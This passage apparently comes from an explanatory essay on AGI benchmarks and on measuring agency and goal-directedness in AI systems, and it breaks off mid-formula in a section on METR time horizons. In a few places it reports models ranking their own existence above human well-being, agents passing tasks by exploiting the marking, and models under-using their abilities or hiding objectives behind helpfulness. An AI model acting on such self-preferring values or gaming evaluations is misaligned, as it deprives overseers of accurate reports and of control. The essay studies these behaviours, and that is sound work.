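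The ARC-AGI tests apply this idea. Each puzzle in the original version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions, such as the persistence of objects. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format but combines several rules, and people need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the original puzzles and 3% on the newer ones (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-2 competition reached 91.25%.

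ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. For each completed level,

level score = (h/a)²,

where *h* is roughly the number of actions that the median successful human tester needed and *a* is the number the AI took. A cap limits the credit for beating the human figure. If the human figure is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. An AI that matches the human testers on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40% for that game.

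At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in the standard setup. Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. Faisal reports that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

That is extraordinary progress at learning unfamiliar games in few moves. It is weaker evidence of efficiency in Chollet's sense, because the score counts only actions inside the game, not what the model learned in training. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser quotes, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than a person despite having read far less.

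Training may also have included practice on ARC puzzles. The foundation found a sign of this in Gemini 3, whose written reasoning used ARC's code numbers for colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. The foundation now keeps most of its games private and tries to exclude systems built for the test from its official ranking. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes such a system, an open model with software and training tailored to the competition. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, largely because of Frieder's design choices, which would not carry over to a different kind of problem.

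The foundation writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it included a game if two of its ten testers finished it, so a typical person may well fail some of them. Even a perfect score would cover only grid games, while the foundation's definition covers any skill a human can learn. Its next test, due in early 2027, is meant to require new ideas.

### Rank among skilled people

*Levels of AGI*, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023 with Legg as a co-author, takes a more practical approach. It grades a system by comparing it with people who have the relevant skill:

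| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

Breadth is a separate dimension with two values, narrow and general. A narrow system performs at its level on one task or a defined set of tasks, while a general system does so on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues placed Deep Blue at the Virtuoso level among narrow systems and the ChatGPT of 2023 at the Emerging level among general ones. This is more informative than Legg and Hutter's single number, which gives Deep Blue a low score despite its skill at chess.

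The scheme provides a way to report results but no test. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to include or how many make up "most". A system that excels at 60% of tasks and does very badly at the rest might count as general on one reading and narrow on another. Physical tasks don't count towards generality, so a system could reach the top level without being able to do any.

### Ten mental abilities

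Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do specify the tasks. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable they borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues give ten of them 10 points each:

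| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now old, but the pattern illustrates what people mean by a "jagged" profile. GPT-5 lost only one point across knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics combined. It lost all ten points on storing new memories, because it could not retain what a user had told it the day before. It also lost seven points on speed and six each on working memory, vision and memory retrieval, where it still stated falsehoods as facts.

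Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model's strengths can hide such gaps. A model with no lasting memory can reread a whole project from its prompt each time, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. They call these workarounds "contortions" and argue that rereading fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. Someone who cares only about results might reply that a workaround that succeeds is an ability like any other, and that people also rely on notebooks. The disagreement matters because a model's memory score may be very different depending on whether the test allows notes.

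*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain makes up for failure in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) describes a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. Its speed earns it nine points, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and they recommend publishing the whole profile because the total could mislead. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would fit the engine comparison better and would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

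### One number from many benchmarks

A statistical approach avoids deciding in advance what the components of intelligence are. Psychologists found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and summarised this with a single "general factor". Benchmark results for AI models show a similar pattern, so Ruan and colleagues could capture most of the differences among public models with one combination of scores. The reason may differ from the human case, however. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which models' abilities correlated strongly with pre-training compute, so the common factor may partly reflect how much training each model received.

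Epoch AI, a research group, uses this regularity in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges dozens of benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that

expected score = σ(a(C − D)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the forecasts by Ruan and colleagues, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 160 should score 73% and one at 174 about 92%. Epoch estimates all these values together from a large table of results. Two models can therefore get comparable numbers without having taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests. This makes it possible to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, although few benchmarks are informative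 about both.

*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable. The scale's zero point and unit are conventions, so a score of 174 is meaningful only relative to other scores. Epoch found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead is about four months of progress at that rate.

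Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tie on the index but are 11 points apart on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, so the index can hide differences in particular skills. For a buyer who needs one skill, results for that skill are more useful. The index also can't reveal weaknesses that all models share. If every model scores zero on a memory test, the fit assigns that test a very high difficulty, and no model's capability estimate falls. Abilities that no benchmark covers don't enter the calculation.

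### Two systems with the same average

Suppose two hypothetical systems take the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, with each domain rescaled to 100 and a score of 70 matching the median skilled adult. Both systems then play a new game level on which the human baseline is 20 actions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 20 | 60 |
| Working memory | 20 | 60 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 60 |
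| Each of the other seven domains | 80 | 60 |
| **Average of the ten domains** | **60** | **60** |
| Domains at or above the median skilled adult | 7 | 0 |
| *Levels of AGI* | Competent | Emerging |
| Actions taken on the new game | 100 | 40 |
| Level score under the ARC-AGI-3 formula | 4% | 25% |

The average doesn't distinguish A from B. *Levels of AGI* ranks A higher because A matches skilled adults in most domains and B in none, while Chollet's measure ranks B higher because B learns the new game in fewer moves. A needs more moves because it is weak in the domains that help with unfamiliar problems. Someone who applied *Levels of AGI* strictly might refuse to call A general because it learns new skills so poorly, but the scheme sets no minimum for any single ability.

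The more useful ranking depends on the job. A hospital that wants medical letters drafted from complete notes would choose A, while B would be the safer choice for a job whose rules change every week. An index built from benchmarks would rank A higher if most benchmarks tested knowledge and mathematics, and B higher if most tested learning.

### Goals and autonomy in the definitions

All these measures describe how well a system does when someone gives it a task. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment supplies the goal through the reward signal. A high Υ means the agent would collect a lot of reward if it received such a signal, and the formula doesn't cover what the agent would do without one. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without an objective, but they set this case aside because nobody could observe such intelligence.

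ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing unprompted action. The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it measures, and the player has to work out what counts as winning. But the prompt contains the sentence "Your goal is to win," so a model that succeeds has inferred what the game's designer wanted but hasn't shown that it would pursue anything without being asked to play.

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave autonomy out of their definition of AGI. Planning is worth one of the 100 points in their scoring. They define two separate types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI: "self-sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely and acquire resources on its own, and "recursive AI", which can carry out AI research without people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that their definition is still ambiguous about whether performance in response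 to prompts is enough.

Morris and colleagues give autonomy its own scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people decide how much autonomy to grant, so a very capable general system can still serve as a tool. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns against inferring sustained, goal-directed behaviour from benchmark results.

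OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition requires autonomy, it excludes a model that needs instructions at every step, even one with full marks on the ten-domain test by Hendrycks and colleagues. It doesn't require every ability that test scores, such as keeping a musical beat, as long as the system does most paid work better than people and without supervision. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived with Astra, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 could not settle whether it met OpenAI's definition.

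A system can be highly autonomous without having goals of its own. A program that runs a company's accounts for a year without help is highly autonomous, but it may do so only because someone told it to.

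## What makes a system an agent, and how goal-directedness is tested

Software engineers would call that accounting program an agent because it runs in a loop: it reads an invoice, decides what to do, acts, and then reads what has changed. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes how a language model becomes an agent in this sense. On its own, the model is stateless, meaning it turns a prompt into a response and retains nothing. Developers put it inside a scaffold, which is software that carries out the actions the model chooses, returns the results and keeps a memory of what happened. The scaffold doesn't change the model's parameters, so the same model can be a chatbot on one website and an agent on another.

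This sense of the word is broad. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, includes anything that one can view as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, such as a thermostat.

Foster prefers a narrower sense of "agent", based on where the course of action comes from. A program that keeps a company's servers running may act for years without a prompt, but it follows rules that a developer wrote, such as starting a new server whenever one fails. A language-model agent can take a goal in plain English and produce a plan that nobody wrote beforehand. Foster writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". He acknowledges that a trained network is also a fixed function, which makes the contrast less sharp than it sounds. What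 is new is that nobody has to model the task in advance.

In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) describe a weak and a strong definition of an agent that the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings proposed in the 1990s. Under the weak definition, an agent runs without direct control, communicates, responds to its surroundings and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The strong definition adds states that we normally attribute to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention, obligation and emotion. AI researchers mostly kept the weak definition, but it is still disputed whether it leaves out something essential.

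### Agency in degrees

Goal-directedness is the degree to which steering towards some outcome explains a system's behaviour. Autonomy is the degree to which the system acts without human direction or correction. Agency combines both with the power to affect an environment. A system can easily be strong in one of these properties and weak in another. For example, a chess engine is strongly goal-directed within a game, but it plays only when someone starts it and can affect only the board.

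Several researchers have therefore replaced the question "is it an agent?" with a profile. Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that make a system more agentic:

- it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
- it affects the world without a person in between;
- it behaves as if it were pursuing a particular objective;
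- it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes a similar profile, made up of goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Including acting for reasons brings back part of the strong definition.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the most detailed scheme, which rates systems from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment. Its rating depends on how much control the system has and on whether the environment is simulated, physical, or reachable only through people. Goal complexity ranges from a single goal that the system pursues directly to goals it generates itself. Generality ranges from one task to every cognitive task people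 can do.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chess engine | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chatbot (ChatGPT-3.5) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated the chatbot and Claude with tools themselves. The chess engine has the ratings they gave AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and the thermostat's ratings follow from their definitions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a current coding agent, which can work for hours without help, would probably get a 4 for autonomy, the level for systems that handle every task on their own in certain circumstances.

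The thermostat and the coding agent both score 3 on efficacy, which seems wrong. The thermostat earns its score by acting on a physical room, though only slightly. The coding agent could delete a company's records, but the scheme has no obvious place for that kind of effect. A system can influence a "mediated" environment only through people, whereas a program that publishes its own code needs no person and touches no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do say that the scheme's weights may need adjusting.

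Autonomy is also hard to put on one scale. A thermostat does its entire job without oversight, so someone could argue for rating it 5 instead of 1. Wilson and colleagues point out that a robot may need no help on a factory floor but a lot in a crowd, or may find its own way but rely on people to tell it where to go. It helps to ask separately who sets the goal and who chooses the means. Carro and Lagnado (2026) separated these questions in experiments on how people assign blame, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*.

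Generality fits least well among the four dimensions, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that not every definition mentions it. An ant pursues food without supervision but can do little else. If generality counts towards agency, a model becomes more of an agent by learning French, even though its goals and independence have not changed.

### Whether an agent needs a mind

All these schemes assume that we can tell when a system has a goal. Philosophers disagree about what that takes.

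Daniel Dennett argued that a system has goals if treating it as having them helps us predict what it will do. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises his three ways of understanding a system. We can look at its physical properties (the physical stance), ask how it was built to work (the design stance), or attribute beliefs and desires to it (the intentional stance). For example, predicting a chess engine's next move by tracking the voltages in its chips is impractical, and predicting it by reading the code is slow. But someone who assumes that the engine is trying to win, and who can find the best move, will usually predict correctly.

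The best argument for this view is that we treat each other the same way. We conclude that a colleague wants a promotion without inspecting her neurons. The view also explains why the thermostat is such a poor example of an agent. Saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees predicts only that it switches on below 20, which we already know. The usual objection is that usefulness depends on who is predicting. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the chess engine's moves from its voltages without mentioning winning.

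On the standard theory in philosophy, by contrast, an agent acts intentionally, and its mental states cause its actions. Wilson and colleagues follow the philosopher Donald Davidson. In their example, someone turns on a light to get to the fridge because she wants to eat and believes that the fridge is in the kitchen. The strength of this account is that it can explain how behavior changes with circumstances. If she learns that the fridge is empty, she will leave the light off, whereas a motion sensor will keep turning it on whenever someone walks past. The two behaved identically until then, and only their inner causes explain the difference.

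Wilson's group recommend making such causes open to inspection with active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience. A program of this kind stores one set of probabilities for how the world is and another for the observations it prefers, and it chooses actions by combining them. This makes the explanation of each action easy to read, but it is doubtful that labelling a set of numbers "desires" does much to show that the program has any. Their demonstration is a program in a small T-shaped maze. Language models have no parts with such labels, so the criterion cannot be applied to them until researchers can identify the corresponding states inside the network. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, drop the requirement for mental states because AI systems already behave like agents whether or not they have them.

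A third view comes from the study of living things. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) requires an agent to be distinct from its surroundings, to be a source of activity, and to regulate that activity by norms, which the paper connects to self-maintenance. A bacterium that fails to swim towards food dies, so finding food is good for the bacterium itself. A thermostat isn't harmed when the room gets cold, and its 20-degree target belongs to its owner. Unlike the other views, this one tells us whose goal it is. The accounting program's goal, for example, is the company's. However, this view is much less useful for predicting behaviour, since a chess engine beats its opponent whether or not it needs to win to survive.

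Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think the dispute has no answer in the form in which people usually put it. They build on the same biological tradition and list four conditions: a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting to inputs. They then argue that an observer has to make a separate choice before judging any of them:

1. **Boundary.** When a person feels her way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
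2. **Source of action.** Whether a system originates its actions depends on which variables we include in our causal description.
3. **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. We need some further principle to exclude such goals as meaningless.
4. **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts. It isn't adaptive if only a change of rule counts.

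They call a set of these choices a reference frame and conclude that agency exists only relative to one. The argument is informal, and they leave a proof to later work. I think the conclusion is right but weaker than it sounds.

A passenger's speed also depends on the frame of reference, but it has a correct value once we specify the train or the track. Some frames are more useful than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's test of predictive value could be used to choose between them. Anyone who calls a model an agent should specify whether they mean the network alone, the network with its scaffold, or the network together with the process that trained it.

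### Testing whether a system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes part of this dispute testable by defining agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

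Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. The test works like this:

1. List the variables: the mouse's choice, its final position, and whether it gets the cheese.
2. For each variable, identify the mechanism that determines it. These are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice, and the rule for placing the cheese.
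3. Change one mechanism, keep the change in place over many trials so that the mouse can learn about it, and check whether any other mechanism changes in response.
4. If the decision rule changes when the consequences of the choice change, treat the choice as a decision. Further comparisons of this kind identify the outcome that the decision serves.

In this example, the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and a mouse on ice slips to the wrong side 25% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. These probabilities swap if the experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time, or if the ice changes so that the mouse slips to the wrong side 75% of the time. After either change, a mouse that is trying to get the cheese will start going left. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would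 behave identically before the change, but it would fail the test by continuing to turn right afterward.

A thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would still switch on the device in a cold room if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most reinforcement learning systems, because the training process adapts to a changed environment, while the finished policy (the fixed rule that selects actions) generally does not. They see this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

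That verdict is less clear for language models, because their parameters are fixed after training but their behaviour can still change within a session. If a prompt says that two buttons have swapped functions, a capable model will probably press the other one and so pass the test for that change. The games in ARC-AGI-3 require similar adaptation, because players have to discover what the controls do.

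The test has three weaknesses. The system has to be able to find out about the change, so a failure may only show that it didn't notice. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter lists, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge and Abel's group later emphasised. Finally, the test gives a yes or no, although goal-directedness comes in degrees.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

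*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops Dennett's idea into a graded measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Under this measure, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming it pursues that outcome helps predict its actions.

To calculate it, a researcher first picks a possible goal and assigns a utility, a number for how desirable it is, to each outcome. The next step is to imagine a range of agents that pursue this goal with different degrees of success and are otherwise as random as possible. "Maximum entropy" refers to that randomness, which keeps the researcher from building in extra assumptions. For a single decision, such an agent chooses action *a* with probability

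P_β(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(a′)),

where U(a) is the expected utility of the action and the sum runs over all available actions. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best action more and more reliably, and if β is negative, it tends to avoid it. The measure is

MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(a) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions and E is the average over the actions that the real system takes. In words, it is how much better the best-fitting imaginary agent predicts the system than a blind guess does. When a system makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

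Consider another mouse, which can see whether the cheese is to the left or the right. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is β = log 2 ≈ 0.69, which also gives 80%. The average log-probability of that prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess gets log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. The same calculation gives the other rows:

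| Moves towards the cheese | Best-fitting β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 1.47 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |

MacDermott and colleagues intend the result in the last row, though it may look like a mistake. A mouse that avoids cheese four times in five is as unlikely to be doing so by accident as one that finds it four times in five. They note that a minus sign would distinguish the two.

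When the goal is unknown, a computer can search many utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. In a small grid world with a cliff and a gust of wind, MacDermott and colleagues tested both this search and the version that scores a specified goal. Making the policy more random lowered its score under both versions. Enlarging the target area lowered an optimal policy's score for the specified goal, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of goal-directedness. The score from the search version stayed high because the search found a narrower goal, reaching the nearest target squares, that fitted the behaviour better.

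MEG depends heavily on the choice of outcome. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation has the highest possible score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. A researcher who leaves out the outcome that matters will get a misleadingly low score. The calculation also requires running different policies in the environment, which may be too slow for complex environments.

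MEG and the causal criterion can give different results for the same system. A trained policy that always reaches the cheese gets the maximum MEG score, but it fails the test of Kenton and colleagues if it keeps going to the old spot after a permanent change to the controls or the cheese. MEG uses only behaviour under the conditions the researcher has sampled. MacDermott and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones that happen to fit the behaviour. The causal test is therefore the better guide to how a system will behave in new conditions, though it is harder to carry out.

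### Whether models use the abilities they have

A clumsy system and a half-hearted one may perform equally badly. Tom Everitt of DeepMind, who worked on both of these measures, later argued that earlier approaches tend to confuse the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

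GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance).

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if the result was poor.

"Performance at full ability" is difficult to estimate. Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate one block's height, and the researchers recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower by an agent that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated were tallest.

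Suppose a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, the simulated agent's tower reaches 17 cm, and the model's reaches 16 cm. The model's score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5, which means it gained half of the extra height that its measuring skill could have given it.

The group tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Besides the tower task, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build such towers despite random disruptions, and do all of this without knowing the heights. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that required measuring, their scores were so close to 1 that the shortfall could be noise.

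The clearest result is that every model put in less effort when measuring was part of a larger task, taking significantly fewer measurements per block than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but continued without doing so. Three of its five readings exceeded the 10 cm maximum height, so they were visibly unreliable.

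Goal-directedness also differed from skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower in isolation, but did no better than the other models when building was part of a larger task. The models ranked roughly the same on goal-directedness across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a stable property. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not come close to using its full ability.

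The missing measurements may have causes other than a lack of drive. Combining subtasks may be a separate skill, which the tests of individual subtasks don't measure. Everitt and colleagues reply that the models nearly always had the right plan, and that longer prompts did not account for the decline. Training may also have taught the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. In that case, a low score reflects a compromise between the goal in the prompt and one learned in training. The researchers accept this possibility, since they measure directedness only towards the goal they specify.

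A high score has a similar limit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with a different objective might still be helpful because helpfulness serves that objective. The block experiments would not detect such an objective. They also used a single toy world and excluded reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies, so the scores provide little evidence about current agents.

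### Whether preferences become coherent with scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that nobody had put in the prompt. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two states they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one state to the other.

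If the preferences are coherent, a single scale of utilities should explain them. The researchers assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², which gives

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

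They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. No scale of utilities can represent a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of such triples. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable, to below 1% in the largest. Larger models also expressed firmer preferences, and a single utility scale fitted their answers better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems "emerge" with scale, meaning that nobody programmed them and they strengthen as models grow, though not necessarily in a sudden jump. They also report some disturbing values, including cases in which models ranked their own existence above human well-being.

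The regularity is striking, but the data don't establish that the models have a value system. The models answered questions about imaginary situations, and the experiment doesn't show that they would act on their answers. A larger model is also better at reading both options and at reproducing the rankings implicit in human writing, so consistency may be another result of general ability. Because the models had to answer "A" or "B", they couldn't reply that they had no preference. Coherence also doesn't require goals, since a printed list of 500 outcomes in order of merit contains no cycles.

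### Whether errors are systematic or erratic

A group from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several other institutions asked almost the opposite question. When a model does something its developers did not intend, does it err in the same direction each time, as a system with the wrong goal might, or differently on each attempt? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, borrowed a standard decomposition from statistics:

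error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is the scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, where all the errors are consistent, to 1, where none are.

Two coding agents might each pass five of ten software tests on every run. One always passes the same five and fails the rest, so its error has no variance and its error-incoherence is 0. The other passes a different random five each time. On every test its total error is 0.5, of which 0.25 is bias² and 0.25 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 50%. The agents have the same score, but a developer could predict only the first agent's failures.

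Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the group also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts were substantially more erratic, although accuracy was similar in both halves.

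The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the researchers call that trend noisy. They also trained small transformers to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As the transformers grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

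Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to a question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it can't undo actions such as payments and try again.

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes well beyond what their experiments show, because the tasks all had well-defined targets and the group believes that little was wrong with the training objectives. They acknowledge that bias could come to dominate as models improve if developers specify an objective badly.

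A fixed goal also need not produce the same wrong answer every time. Suppose a model has the goal of failing a four-option multiple-choice test, so it always picks at random among the three wrong answers. Under the Brier score, one of three versions of the measure the group tried, a third of the model's error counts as variance, even though all of the error serves the goal. The measure tracks how consistent outcomes are, and a goal can produce varied outcomes if many of them serve it equally well.

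Mazeika's group found more coherence with scale, while Hägele's group often found less. Much of this difference comes from how they handled variation in a model's answers. Mazeika's group combined repeated answers before looking for cycles, which removed the scatter Hägele's group set out to measure. Mazeika's group also used short questions, and Hägele's group too found that consistency grew with scale on easy questions. A large model could therefore have stable average preferences and still act erratically in any given long task. Neither group tested whether a model steers towards the outcomes it ranks highly in a questionnaire over hundreds of actions.

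## Measuring how long a system can work on its own

A model that acts erratically, or cuts corners once a job has several parts, will struggle more with a day's work than with a single question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well agents handle long jobs by their time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human.

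### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the script from a list of four file names. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. Working out from examples how to convert one data format into another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading program by writing code for graphics chips takes eight hours. The calculation goes like this:

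1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give 4 hours. If nobody has tried the task, or nobody has succeeded, a researcher estimates the length.
2. A model in a scaffold attempts each task several times, within limits on time and tokens. A program marks each attempt, and reviewers check for attempts that passed by exploiting the marking.
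3. METR fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

If t is the length of a task, h the 50% horizon and s the slope per doubling of length, the curve is

P(success) = σ(s · log₂(h/t)),

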